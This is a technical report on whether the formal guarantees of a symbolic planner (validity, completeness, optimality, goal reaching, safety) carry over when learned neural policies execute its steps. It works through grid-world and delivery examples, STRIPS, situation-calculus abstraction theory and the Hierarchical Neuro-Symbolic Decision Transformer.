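# Whether a symbolic planner's guarantees survive when learned policies carry out its steps

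## What a planner guarantees, and what a learned policy changes

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that works out in advance a sequence of actions leading from a known starting situation to a goal. It uses a symbolic model, which lists facts that may be true or false and actions with rules for how each one changes the facts. Because the model is finite and its rules are explicit, researchers can prove theorems about planners, for instance that every plan a given planner returns is correct according to its model.

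Robots and simulated agents act through motor commands or single moves, which are at a much lower level than such facts. Some designers therefore build agents in two layers. A symbolic planner chooses the high-level steps, and a learned policy picks the low-level actions for each step. A policy is a rule that maps the agent's current state to its next action or to probabilities over actions. A learned policy, usually a neural network, is one that training has fitted to recorded data or improved by trial and error. Baheri and Alm (2025), in *Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic Decision Transformer*, give the usual reason for combining the two, which is that purely symbolic systems struggle in uncertain or high-dimensional environments, while learned hierarchies without symbols lack explicit logical constraints.

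The theorems are about the planner. How much they imply about the whole agent's behaviour is a separate question, as a small example shows.

### Operators and plans

One example is a grid of two five-by-five rooms separated by a wall with one locked door. The agent starts in a corner of the first room. A key lies in the opposite corner, eight moves away, and the goal cell is in the second room. The key works once and then stays in the lock. Baheri and Alm run their experiments in similar grids. The low-level state consists of the agent's cell, whether the agent holds the key, and whether the door is open. There are 51 cells, counting the doorway, so there are at most 51 × 2 × 2 = 204 states.

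The planner's model is far smaller, with five facts and three symbolic operators. Symbolic operators are high-level actions that the designer describes by their preconditions (facts that must hold beforehand) and their effects (facts they make true or false).

| Operator | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickKey | KeyOnFloor | HasKey | KeyOnFloor |
| OpenDoor | HasKey, DoorLocked | DoorOpen | DoorLocked, HasKey |
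| GoToGoal | DoorOpen | AtGoal | none |

Nilsson and Fikes (1970) introduced this format in *STRIPS* for a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute, and called the two kinds of effect the add list and the delete list. The format was a practical answer to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. An earlier system needed explicit axioms for this, such as an axiom that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes listed only the facts that an operator changes and assumed that all others persist.

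Checking a plan is then a matter of bookkeeping. An operator o applies in a symbolic state s if all its preconditions are in s, and the next state is (s − delete(o)) ∪ add(o). For the plan PickKey, OpenDoor, GoToGoal the calculation runs as follows:

- The start is {KeyOnFloor, DoorLocked}.
- PickKey applies and gives {HasKey, DoorLocked}.
- OpenDoor applies and gives {DoorOpen}.
- GoToGoal applies and gives {DoorOpen, AtGoal}, which contains the goal fact AtGoal.

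If OpenDoor came first, the check would fail immediately because HasKey is missing. Delete lists matter as much as add lists. If the grid had a second locked door and OpenDoor did not delete HasKey, the planner would accept a plan that opens both doors with one single-use key.

### Policies and options

Nilsson and Fikes distinguished an operator from its routine, the program that moves the robot. Planning applies operators to a model, and only the routines cause anything to happen. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, illustrate the difference with the action "open door", which changes one fact in the model. The robot has to identify the type of door, move close to the knob, grasp it, turn it, and pull while moving back, monitoring the movement throughout. The model can be so brief because classical planning assumes a finite world that changes only when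 the agent acts, actions with a single predictable outcome, full knowledge of the current state, and no explicit time. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso concede that few if any real environments satisfy all these assumptions, but they defend the simplification because such models are much easier to build and use, and because the remaining errors may be acceptable if they are rare and mild.

The standard formalism for the lower layer is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the probabilities of the possible next states depend only on that state and action. Each transition also yields a numerical reward. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, write the value of a policy π from state s as the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. An optimal policy maximizes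 this value in every state. In the grid, a move might take effect with probability 0.9 and leave the agent where it was with probability 0.1. Because an optimal policy maximizes an average over runs, it can still fail in a particular run.

An option packages a policy so that a higher layer can treat it as one action. Sutton and colleagues define it by three components: an initiation set I of states in which the option may start, a policy π that selects actions while it runs, and a termination condition β, where β(s) is the probability that the option stops on reaching state s. Their example is again a door. The policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, the option terminates when the door is open, and the initiation set contains only states with a door present. The book *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents options as the most widely used formalism for temporally extended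 actions, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) still builds on the same three components.

The definition of an option does not guarantee that the option will succeed. Sutton and colleagues describe a robot-arm policy that stops when the arm reaches its target position or when an unexpected event moves the arm outside the states the policy can handle. They also allow options that time out. If the first of two options in a sequence stops outside the second's initiation set, their rule is to omit the second.

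Operators and options nevertheless resemble each other, and Sartor, Oddi and colleagues (2024) use this resemblance in *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems* to turn one into the other. Under their mapping, an operator's preconditions should describe the states where an option can start, and its effects should describe the states where the option stops. A sub-goal policy is a policy that a designer trains to bring about one operator's effects. Its entry set contains the states from which it may start, and its exit set contains the states in which it counts as finished.

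### Five things "formal guarantee" can mean

A claim that a two-layer agent has formal guarantees may refer to any of these properties:

1. Validity: each operator's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and the last symbolic state contains the goal. A planner that returns only valid plans is sound.
2. Completeness: the planner finds a plan whenever its model contains one.
3. Optimality: no other valid plan has a lower cost in the model.
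4. Goal reaching: when the agent runs the plan, it ends in a low-level state where the goal really holds, always or with a stated probability.
5. Safety: while it runs, the agent never enters a forbidden low-level state, again always or with a stated probability.

Validity, completeness and optimality concern the planner and its model, and can be proved without any information about the grid. Validity follows from the bookkeeping above. The other two depend on the search algorithm, and Ghallab and colleagues give the conditions. Breadth-first search, which tries all shorter plans before any longer one, always terminates on a classical problem and finds a plan if one exists. That plan is a shortest one, but not necessarily a lowest-cost one. A* search ranks partial plans by their cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, and it returns a lowest-cost plan if the estimate never exceeds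 the true remaining cost. Greedy search without backtracking may miss a plan that exists.

"Cheapest" also means only the lowest total cost in the planner's model. Suppose the first room held two keys, one beside the agent and one in the far corner, with a separate operator for each. If every operator has a cost of 1, the two plans have equal cost, and a provably optimal planner may send the agent to the far corner.

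Whether the agent reaches its goal depends on factors that the planner's model omits. Suppose a policy always chooses a correct direction on the eight moves to the key, but each move fails with probability 0.1. The agent arrives within eight steps in 43% of runs, within twelve steps in 99.6%, and with probability 1 if there is no time limit. A success rate therefore means little without the time limit and the noise level. Failures also compound along a plan. If each sub-goal policy succeeds with probability 0.95 whenever the previous one has succeeded, a three-step plan works about 86% of the time and a twenty-step plan about 36%, although both plans are valid.

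A program can report success without having reached its goal. Ghallab and colleagues give a simple procedure, Run-Plan, which observes the state, checks that the next action applies, performs it, and returns "success" once no actions remain. The basic version doesn't test for the goal, though Ghallab and colleagues supply an extra line that does. Without that line, Run-Plan would return success even if GoToGoal stopped one cell short.

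Safety is also separate from reaching the goal. Suppose the agent must never enter a certain cell in the first room. No fact in the table mentions that cell, so the policy for PickKey could cross it while carrying out a valid plan. The agent could then reach the goal unsafely, while an agent that never moves would be safe but would not reach the goal.

### The premise that connects model and world

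There is an exact statement of what would carry validity over to execution. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, call their original solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and refer to the logician Vladimir Lifschitz for a satisfactory semantics. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, a computer-checked version of Lifschitz's 1987 theorem, represents a real action as a function that takes a state and returns the next state, or returns nothing if the action cannot run. An operator description is sound for that action if four things are true in every state where the precondition holds:

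- the action can run;
- every fact on the add list is true afterwards;
- every fact on the delete list is false afterwards, unless the add list also contains it;
- every other fact keeps its value.

If all the action descriptions are sound in this sense, and the description of the initial state is true, then any plan that is valid in the model can run in the world, and everything the model predicts about the final state is true. The proof is by induction on the steps of the plan. The first action's precondition holds in the model and therefore in the world, so the action can run. Because the action's description is sound, the model's description of the resulting state is also true, and the same argument applies to each later action.

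The soundness of the descriptions is a premise here, and the planner does nothing to establish it. The computer-checked file does prove the premise in one case, where the "real" action is itself computed from the operator's add and delete lists. That settles the matter for a simulation of the model. When a neural network carries out the step, someone has to establish the premise by other means, and it is a demanding one. It requires the policy for PickKey to succeed from every state in which KeyOnFloor is true, and to disturb no other fact on the way. It also treats the action as a function with one outcome per state, which a grid with failing moves does not provide unless the policy can retry for as long as it needs. (Bisimulation, a matching in which the high-level and low-level models can copy each other's every step, is a stricter relation between the two layers.)

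Hand-written routines can violate the premise too, but learning changes the kind of evidence available. A programmer can read a routine and argue through its cases. A trained network's behaviour comes from its data and optimisation, and the usual evidence for it is a success rate over sampled runs. The premise, however, covers all states that satisfy the precondition, including those that nobody sampled.

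### Two maps, and how each can be wrong

In Baheri and Alm's notation, two functions connect the layers. The abstraction map φ takes a low-level state and returns the set of facts true in it. The sub-goal map ψ takes an operator and returns a target for the sub-goal policy. In the grid, φ turns "cell (1,1), key not held, door closed" into {KeyOnFloor, DoorLocked}, and ψ might turn PickKey into the target "cell (5,5), key held". The planner starts from φ of the initial state. During execution, Baheri and Alm count a sub-goal as achieved when φ of the current state contains the operator's effects.

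φ can misclassify the state. Sartor and colleagues treat a symbol as the name of a test, together with the set of low-level states that pass it. If the test for HasKey passes when the agent is only standing on the key's cell, PickKey ends before the agent has picked up the key, and the agent heads for the door without it. The monitoring software can't detect the error because it gets its information through the same φ.

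A subtler fault, which the table of operators above has, is that φ can be accurate but too coarse. If the agent starts in the second room, with the door locked and the key still in the first room, the facts are again {KeyOnFloor, DoorLocked}. The planner therefore returns the same three-step plan, which is correct under its model, but the agent cannot carry out the first step. The goal cell is a short walk away, but even a complete search cannot find that solution because GoToGoal requires DoorOpen. The designer has to either add facts about which room the agent is in or guarantee that it always starts in the first.

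The map ψ can also produce an incomplete target. If the target is "cell (5,5)" without "key held", the agent goes to the right place but leaves the key on the floor. A correct φ would at least expose this failure, since HasKey never becomes true. ψ also receives only the operator as input, so if the key is elsewhere in the next episode, ψ still maps PickKey to the old cell unless the designer writes the location into the operator. Neither map reveals a further failure, in which PickKey may finish as intended in the far corner, while the policy for OpenDoor has trained only from cells next to the door. The symbolic precondition HasKey is then true, but the agent is outside the entry set of its next policy.

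### An old distinction

Planning researchers have long known that a correct plan may fail. In 1994 Young and Moore, in *DPOCL*, proposed a planner for discourse, in which the actions are utterances and the effects are changes in what a hearer believes. They argued that such planners should be formally sound and complete, using a stricter standard of completeness than usual, which requires that the planner be able to find all solutions. But they noted that soundness "does not guarantee the success of the plans it produces", since a hearer may not believe what a speaker asserts. They valued soundness because a sound plan records which step supplies which precondition, and after a failure that record helps to locate the error in the model and to plan again. If the door in the grid stays shut, the record can be used to trace the failure back to the precondition HasKey and the step that supplies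 it, PickKey.

Shakey, the robot for which Fikes and Nilsson designed STRIPS, had already shown the same thing in hardware. Fikes and Nilsson recall that after Shakey executed a plan, the resulting state often differed from the one the planner expected, because of faults in the world model, the robot's effectors, or both. They wrote an execution monitor that checked after each step whether the facts needed for the rest of the plan were true. The monitor made no allowance for sensor error, so in this report's terms it treated φ as correct.

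A proof about a planner can therefore be correct without establishing what the agent will do. Evaluating a claim that a system keeps a planner's guarantees once learned policies carry out the steps requires knowing which of the five properties its designers claim, under which assumptions, and who verifies that those assumptions hold.

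## A logical theory in which the guarantee carries over exactly

The premise of Lifschitz's theorem compares an operator with one real action. A sub-goal policy usually takes many low-level actions to carry out one operator, so the operator has to be compared with the whole sequence. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024), in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, make this comparison in formal logic. They describe the same agent at a high and a low level, and prove when conclusions about high-level plans also hold at the low level. A designer writes both descriptions, and neither contains a neural network, but the theory still specifies what would have to be true of a learned policy for a planner's guarantee to carry over in full.

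### Two descriptions of one delivery

Both descriptions use the situation calculus, a predicate logic for worlds that change. A situation is a history consisting of the initial situation S₀ and the actions that have occurred since. An action theory contains axioms about the initial situation, a precondition axiom for each action, and an axiom for each changeable fact that determines its value after every action. The axioms for changeable facts serve the same purpose as the add and delete lists in STRIPS. The initial axioms may leave some facts unspecified, which a STRIPS state cannot do. A model of the theory is a complete way the world could be that satisfies the axioms, and the theory entails a statement if the statement is true in every model.

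In the running example, shipment 123 has to travel from a warehouse to a café. The high-level theory has two actions, takeRoute and deliver. Route A leads from the warehouse to a location L2, and routes B and C lead from L2 to the café. Priority shipments may not use route B, and the theory does not specify whether shipment 123 is one.

The low-level theory covers individual roads, closures and the weather, and its actions are takeRoad, unload and getSignature. The agent cannot take a closed road. It also cannot take a road to location L3 in bad weather or with an express shipment. Initially the weather is good, one road is closed, and shipment 123 is an express shipment.

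A refinement mapping, m, connects the two. It assigns a low-level program to each high-level action and a low-level formula to each high-level fact.

| High level | Low level |
|---|---|
| Take route A | Take some road to L1, then some road from L1 to the end of the route |
| Take route B | The same, through L3 |
| Take route C | The same, through L4 |
| Deliver | Unload, then get a signature |
| Priority | The weather is bad or the shipment is express |
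| Delivered | The shipment is unloaded and someone has signed for it |

The programs are written in ConGolog, a language for agent programs that allows tests, loops and free choices such as "take some road to L1". Every completed execution of an action's program counts as a refinement of that action. The formulas correspond to φ. The programs specify more than ψ does, because they restrict both how the agent may act on the way and where it should end up.

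### Matching the two levels

The central notion is a bisimulation between a high-level model and a low-level model. It is a relation that pairs situations of one with situations of the other, starting with the two initial situations. For every pair, three conditions must hold:

1. Each high-level fact is true in the high-level situation exactly when its formula is true in the low-level situation.
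2. If a high-level action is possible in the high-level situation, its program has a completed execution from the low-level situation, and the two resulting situations are again a pair.
3. If the program has a completed execution from the low-level situation, the action is possible in the high-level situation, and the two resulting situations are again a pair.

The requirement applies to every completed execution, and a high-level action has only one result. Every way of completing a program must therefore produce the same high-level facts, although the low-level details may differ.

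Since each theory can have many models, Banihashemi and colleagues define two relations between theories. The high-level theory is a sound abstraction if every low-level model has a bisimilar high-level model, and a complete abstraction if every high-level model has a bisimilar low-level model. With soundness, whatever the high-level theory entails about plans is true at the low level. With completeness, the high-level theory also entails everything about high-level actions and facts that the low-level theory does. (A planner's soundness and completeness are different properties.)

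The delivery theory is sound but incomplete. The high-level theory does not entail that the agent can take route A, then route B, then deliver, but it does not rule this plan out either, because in some of its models the shipment is ordinary. At the low level the shipment is express, so the agent can't take any road to L3, and the program for route B has no completed execution. If the designer adds to the high-level theory that shipment 123 has priority, along with a full list of which routes connect which places, the abstraction becomes complete as well, and the theory rules out the plan.

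In the set notation of STRIPS, a fact missing from the state is false rather than open. A designer who encoded the delivery this way and left out Priority would be asserting that the shipment is ordinary. The theory would then be unsound, and a planner could return the impossible plan as valid.

Banihashemi and colleagues also give an example of a high-level theory that is complete without being sound. At the low level, action A makes a fact R true if another fact Q is true, and action B requires R. The low-level theory doesn't specify whether Q is true. In the high-level theory Q is false, so B can never run. Every high-level model has a low-level counterpart, but the low-level models in which Q is true have no high-level counterpart, and in those models the conclusion about B is wrong. A complete abstraction can still narrow a search for plans, but someone has to check each result at the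 low level.

### What soundness proves about plans

Let α be a sequence of high-level actions and G a goal. The formula Do(m(α), S₀, s) means that the programs for α, started in S₀, can finish in situation s. Theorem 5 of Banihashemi and colleagues covers sound abstractions. If the high-level theory entails that α can run and that G holds afterwards, then the low-level theory entails

∃s [ Do(m(α), S₀, s) and m(G) holds in s ].

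Every valid high-level plan has at least one executable refinement that reaches the goal. If the plan is to take route A, then route C, then deliver, one such refinement is to drive along four particular roads, unload and get a signature.

The refinement may differ from model to model. If the low-level theory didn't specify which of two parallel roads was closed, a working road would exist in either case, but no fixed route would work in both. With complete information at the low level, there is only one model, so the theorem yields a definite sequence of actions.

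Corollaries 6 and 7 are stronger in one respect, because they concern all refinements. Any two completed executions of m(α) agree on every high-level fact, so if one of them achieves G, all of them do:

∀s [ if Do(m(α), S₀, s), then m(G) holds in s ].

A further theorem rules out dead ends between steps. If some refinement of the whole plan can run, then after any completed refinement of its first steps, the next step still has a refinement. Corollary 9 combines these results to show that a program can refine the plan one step at a time, in any way that completes each step, without ever having to revise an earlier one. If each of three steps had ten candidate refinements, the program would examine at most 30 candidates instead of up to 1,000 combinations. An execution may still get stuck inside a single step, for instance by taking a road that leads only to a closed one.

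### Checking the match

Nobody can inspect all the models of a theory one by one. Theorem 10 replaces that task with three conditions, which together are necessary and sufficient for soundness:

- The low-level axioms about the initial situation entail the translation of every high-level axiom about it.
- After any sequence of completed high-level actions, the translated precondition of each action is true exactly when the action's program has a completed execution.
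- After any such sequence, every completed execution of a program changes the high-level facts exactly as the high-level axioms predict.

These conditions are weaker than the premise of Lifschitz's theorem in one respect. His premise covers every state in which an operator's precondition holds, while Theorem 10 covers only situations that the agent can reach from the start by completing high-level actions. The conditions are also stronger in one respect, since a precondition must not exclude cases in which the program would succeed.

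The grid with the locked door can serve as a test, assuming that moves never fail and that the agent starts in the first room. Each operator's program is any number of moves followed by a final step, which is picking up the key for PickKey, unlocking the door for OpenDoor, and testing that the agent is on the goal cell for GoToGoal. All three conditions then hold. For instance, while the key is on the floor the door is locked, so the agent is still in the first room and can reach the key. The table of three operators is therefore a sound abstraction of the grid. It is also complete, because its initial description determines whether each fact is true. If the agent starts in the second room, the condition on preconditions fails in both directions, because PickKey's precondition is true although its program cannot finish, and GoToGoal's is false although its program can.

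For larger problems, Banihashemi and colleagues describe a tool by Luo that uses a model checker to determine whether a sound and complete abstraction exists for a given mapping. It handles medium-sized problems from classical planning in reasonable time. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction*, compute the high-level theory itself, including its preconditions and effects, from a low-level theory and a restricted kind of mapping. Both methods need a written low-level theory as input, which someone would have to write for a robot in a kitchen. Luo's tool also requires programs without loops, which rules out a sub-goal policy that keeps acting until it reaches its target.

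### What a learned policy inherits

Each run of a learned policy produces one sequence of low-level actions. If that sequence is a completed execution of the mapped program, Corollary 7 applies, and the planner's conclusion about the goal is true of the agent. The guarantee therefore holds for the policy if, from every situation in which the planner may call it, every run takes only actions that the program permits and stops where the program may end. Training does not ensure either property, because a policy can earn a high average reward or closely fit recorded data and still have runs that never complete the program.

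The theorem about valid plans guarantees that a refinement exists, regardless of how a policy behaves. In the grid, a refinement of PickKey exists from each of the 25 cells of the first room, and this would remain true even if the trained policy moved back and forth between two cells forever. A policy can also fail in the transition between steps. The theory guarantees that some refinement of OpenDoor starts from the far corner, but a policy trained only next to the door may not find it.

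In this theory, every completed execution has the predicted effects if the abstraction is sound, so an engineer only has to test how often the policy completes the program. If it does so in 95% of runs, the predicted effects hold in at least 95% of runs. This inference also requires a correct test for completion, which again depends on φ.

A designer might try to make completion easy by writing a very permissive program, such as the "any number of moves" in the grid, but such a program can violate the condition on effects. Suppose one cell of the first room contained a pressure plate that switched off the light, and the planner's model included the fact LightOn. Some executions of the program would cross the plate and others would not, so they would differ in whether LightOn held afterward, and the abstraction would be unsound. A program that forbids stepping on the plate restores soundness,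 but then the policy has to avoid the plate in every run. When refinements differ in their high-level effects, Banihashemi and colleagues suggest either choosing more abstract facts or splitting the high-level action into several. Dropping LightOn would follow the first suggestion, but the planner could then no longer reason about the light.

Of the five properties that a claim of formal guarantees may refer to, validity and goal reaching carry over under these conditions. If the abstraction is also complete, the high-level model contains every high-level plan that provably works at the low level. Optimality does not carry over, because the theory has no action costs. Safety carries over only in part, because the results describe high-level facts at the end of a step. The agent could still cross a forbidden cell during a step, unless the program itself forbids it.

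### Weaker conditions from hierarchical planning

Planning researchers had studied less demanding relations between levels long before this theory. Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, analysed ABSTRIPS-style planners, which create an abstract level by dropping some of the operators' preconditions. If OpenDoor no longer requires HasKey, the abstract plan in the grid is OpenDoor, GoToGoal, and the planner refines it by inserting PickKey at the front. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a concrete solution exists, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a concrete one, so it never has to go back for a different abstract solution. A second locked door with an unobtainable key would break the property, because the abstract plan through that door has no refinement even though a solution through the other door exists. Bacchus and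 Yang gave syntactic conditions that are sufficient for the property and that a program can check in polynomial time.

The upward solution property is the opposite requirement, that every concrete solution corresponds to some abstract one. ABSTRIPS hierarchies always have this property, since dropping preconditions cannot exclude a plan. The operator table for the grid lacks it when the agent starts in the second room.

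The downward refinement property requires only that refinements exist, not that they all have the same effects. Even so, Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, call it a strong requirement that hierarchies often fail to meet in practice. They replace it with a probability p that the planner can refine a given abstract solution to the next level, so that p = 1 is the original property. In their model, each solution has B candidate refinements, which are good independently of one another, and a good solution has no good refinement with probability (1 − p)^B, or 12.5% when p = 0.5 and B = 3. In their experiments, abstraction sped up search only in hierarchies where most abstract solutions had refinements, and slowed it in some others.

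This probability is different from a policy's success rate. Suppose 90% of the planner's plans have a refinement, and the learned policies complete 80% of those that do. The agent then succeeds in 72% of cases. More training could raise the 80%, but the agent cannot succeed in more than 90% of cases without a better symbolic model.

In 2007, Marthi, Russell and Wolfe developed another account, called angelic semantics. They describe a high-level plan by its reachable set, the set of states that at least one of its refinements can reach. The name comes from the assumption that whoever chooses among the refinements does so in the agent's interest. Exact reachable sets can be hard to compute, so the planner uses two approximations. The optimistic set contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones, while the pessimistic set contains only reachable states but may omit some.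 If the pessimistic set contains a goal state, the plan has a refinement that reaches the goal. If the optimistic set contains no goal state, the planner can discard the plan. If neither holds, it has to examine the plan in more detail.

Suppose the grid had an operator EnterSecondRoom, whose program is to walk through the open door and stop anywhere in the second room. Its reachable set is all 25 cells of that room, including the goal cell, so in the angelic sense this operator alone reaches the goal. A trained policy for the operator might always stop just inside the door and so reach only one of the 25 cells. Training has then fixed the stopping cell, which the planner's reasoning treated as a free choice. The safe reading for such a policy is the demonic one, in which a plan must work for every state where the policy may stop. A policy that takes the desired end state as an input lets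 the planner choose that state, as long as the policy does reach the states it is given.

Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, use the angelic idea to examine which details a symbolic model can safely omit. In one example, a gripper picks up a block and places it elsewhere. If the model omits whether the gripper is holding the block, the action "place" has two possible outcomes, because the block moves only if the gripper was holding it. In reality, picking up and then placing always moves the block. The abstract state doesn't record whether the pickup happened, so an action's effect depends on the history as well as the state. On the demonic reading, no plan in this model is certain to move any block. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, for deterministic systems, a model avoids this problem if it keeps every fact that appears in an action's precondition.

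A learned policy makes that condition hard to meet, because nobody has written down its preconditions, and anything in the input that changes the network's behaviour may act as one. Srivastava and colleagues describe a robot emptying a dishwasher under a model that records the positions of the dishes but not their exact shapes and poses. Even with perfect sensors and motors, a policy that is optimal in the model may reach for a plate while a spatula blocks every possible grasp. The designer could list failure as a possible outcome of grasping, but would then have to work out every result that the omitted details make possible, including broken dishes scattered around the kitchen, and the abstract model would lose its simplicity.

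### When the environment also chooses

In the theory described so far, the agent makes every free choice in a program. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2023) extends the theory to actions with several outcomes by splitting each action into the agent's part and the environment's reaction. In its example, a car has to drive from location 11 to location 13 and may get a flat tyre on any road. Spare tyres are available only at locations 21, 22 and 31. The high-level action "drive and try to fix" has three outcomes: no flat, a flat that the agent has repaired, and a flat that it could not repair.

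A weak plan reaches the goal if the environment cooperates. Driving through location 12 is such a plan, since it fails if a tyre goes flat on the way there. A strong plan reaches the goal whatever the environment does. Here it takes the longer way through 21, 31 and 22, where the agent can repair any flat, and a flat on the last road does no harm because the car has arrived. (The strategy that Banihashemi and colleagues print for this also requires a spare tyre at every next location. Read literally, it would leave the car waiting at 22, because location 13 has none, so the last road needs an exception.)

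Bisimulation is enough to carry weak plans over to the low level. Strong plans need an additional condition, because a program that can complete may also get stuck or run forever. Banihashemi and colleagues offer two such conditions. The stricter one requires that every execution of a high-level action's program eventually terminates, and they remark that a "dumb executor" is then sufficient. The weaker one requires only that the agent has a strategy for completing the program against all reactions. Under either condition, a strong high-level plan has a refinement that is a strong low-level plan (Theorem 17).

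The weaker condition ensures only that a strategy exists, so a learned policy still has to find it through training. Under the stricter condition, the policy only has to choose actions that the program permits. If the program for PickKey allowed only moves that shorten the distance to the key, and moves never failed, any sequence of permitted choices would reach the key in at most eight moves. Even an untrained network would complete the step if separate software blocked every move the program didn't permit.

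The difficulty returns when moves are noisy. If each move fails with probability 0.1, there is an endless run in which every move fails. This run has probability zero, but it still counts as an execution in the logic, so PickKey violates even the weaker condition. Other researchers have adapted the framework by assuming fairness, which means roughly that an action repeated forever eventually produces each of its outcomes. A probabilistic version of the framework requires the agent's degrees of belief in high-level statements to be exactly equal at the two levels. Banihashemi and colleagues say that this may be too strict for some applications, and a success rate estimated from sampled runs could hardly satisfy it.

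The designer can also write failure into the high-level model. In another delivery example from the 2023 paper, taking a route either succeeds or fails, and after a failure the agent is back where it started. That description is accurate only if each failed run ends at the starting point, and Banihashemi and colleagues assume that the road back is always available. A policy that stops halfway would produce an outcome the model does not contain.

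### When the plan is a true account of what happened

People who supervise a two-layer agent often see only its plan. Checking whether the plan truly describes the agent's behaviour requires mapping its low-level actions back to high-level ones, and more than one high-level action may fit. If one high-level action allows the low-level action C or D, and another allows D or E, an observer who sees D cannot tell which high-level action the agent has carried out.

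Banihashemi and colleagues prove that a low-level run made up of completed high-level actions has exactly one high-level description if the mapping meets three requirements:

- No completed execution of one high-level action is also a complete or partial execution of another.
- Once an execution is complete, the same program cannot extend it.
- Every completed execution contains at least one low-level action.

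A mapping can easily break these rules, as the programs for the grid show. GoToGoal consists of any number of moves and a test, so an agent on the goal cell could walk away and return within the same execution, and an agent already there could complete the program without doing anything. The moves that lead to the goal could also be the start of OpenDoor. Adding a special "stop" action at the end of GoToGoal removes all three problems, because no other program contains it and nothing in GoToGoal follows it.

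Every low-level run also has a unique longest initial part that consists of completed high-level actions, whether or not the mapping meets the three requirements. After the agent has taken the two roads through L1 to L2, the only description is that it has taken route A. The high-level theory then implies that the shipment is at L2, that route B or route C might come next, and that delivery is not yet possible. If the agent later unloads at the café and drives away without a signature, the longest such part ends with its arrival. The unloading began a delivery that the agent never finished, so a log that listed all three of the planner's operators would be false.

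Banihashemi and colleagues add a constraint that every possible low-level run must be a complete or partial execution of some high-level sequence. This ensures that what follows the longest describable part of a run is always the beginning of some high-level action. A policy that is free to choose any low-level action will generally violate the constraint. For example, an agent that drives to L1 and then turns back to the warehouse has carried out no high-level action, even if "take route A" is still in its plan. They mention a weaker version that covers only the behaviours a given agent can produce, but applying it to a trained network would require knowing what those behaviours are. If the observer lacks complete information about the low level, different models can yield different descriptions of the same run, a case they leave for future work.

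A unique description covers only the actions, not their causes. If a policy ignored its operator and always drove through L1, "took route A" would still describe its runs correctly whenever the planner happened to choose route A. To find out whether the plan guided the behaviour, an observer would have to change the operator and see whether the policy's actions change too.

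## The Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic Decision Transformer: a claim of preserved guarantees

In the theory of exact abstraction, a designer writes a program for every high-level action, and a conclusion about the plan applies to the agent as long as the agent follows those programs. Baheri and Alm replace the programs with a trained neural network. Their two layers are connected by a two-way mapping, in which φ maps states up to facts and ψ maps operators down to sub-goals. They conclude that this mapping preserves the formal guarantees of symbolic planning, and support this with two theorems and experiments in grid worlds.

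Baheri and Alm posted two versions of the paper in March 2025 and a third on 29 May. The May version has different bounds in both theorems and adds comparisons with a purely symbolic agent and with other hierarchical agents. A conference on neurosymbolic learning published the paper in September 2025, with an abstract that differs from the May abstract by one word and one comma.

### How the agent runs

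A run of the agent goes through these steps:

1. φ reads the initial state and gives the planner a set of facts.
2. A breadth-first search looks for the sequence of operators with the lowest total cost. The cost is usually the same for every operator.
3. ψ turns the next operator into a sub-goal, such as a cell to reach or a position for a robot's gripper.
4. The network takes in the recent states, actions and rewards together with the sub-goal, and puts out one low-level action. This repeats at every time step.
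5. After each action, the agent tests whether φ of the current state contains the operator's effects. If it does, the next operator begins. If a failure condition arises first, the planner searches again from the current state.

The network is a decision transformer, a design that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. A transformer predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it, and language models use the same architecture to predict words. In a decision transformer, the sequence is a record of behaviour made up of states, actions and rewards, and the network learns which action came next. The usual version also has an input for the total reward that the rest of the run should bring, so that a user can ask for actions like those in good runs. Baheri and Alm add the sub-goal as a further input. They cut recorded runs into segments, label each segment with its sub-goal, and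 choose the network's weights θ to minimize the average of

−log p_θ(aₜ | states so far, earlier actions, sub-goals so far).

This makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. The expression contains no term for whether the operator's effects occurred, so the network learns to achieve a sub-goal only to the extent that the recorded segments show how. The recorded runs came from random exploration of the grid, so many of the actions the network learns to imitate were detours.

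### What the two maps leave open

A map in each direction is not yet a correspondence between the layers. For a planner's conclusions to carry over, the maps have to agree with each other and with the policy. If the agent starts operator o in state s and the policy stops in state s′, the facts should have changed exactly as the operator's description predicts:

φ(s′) = (φ(s) − delete(o)) ∪ add(o).

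This is the condition on effects from the theory of exact abstraction, written for a single operator. Baheri and Alm neither state it as an assumption nor derive it. Their definitions allow a ψ whose target is unrelated to the operator's effects, and a policy that reaches its target but makes preconditions of later operators false.

The stopping test makes up for part of this while the agent is running. The agent moves on only when φ of the current state contains the effects of o, so a badly chosen target shows up as an operator that never finishes. However, the test covers only the facts that o is meant to make true. If the policy for PickKey dropped some other item on the way to the key, the test would still pass.

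Illanes, Yan and colleagues stated the missing condition five years earlier in *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studies agents that follow a symbolic plan with policies learned by trial and error. They call a symbolic model consistent with an environment if, for every planning action, the optimal policy for that action stops with probability 1 and satisfies the equation above from every state where the action's preconditions hold. They add that consistency is hard to establish because it depends on how optimal policies behave in a possibly complex environment. They assume it only in their proofs.

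One of their own test environments violates it. In a grid modelled on Minecraft, an agent that carries wood across a cell with a tool bench automatically turns the wood into a plank, even if the plan needs the wood for something else. The policy that causes this may already be the best one for its sub-goal, since the shortest route may cross the bench, in which case further training on that sub-goal would not help.

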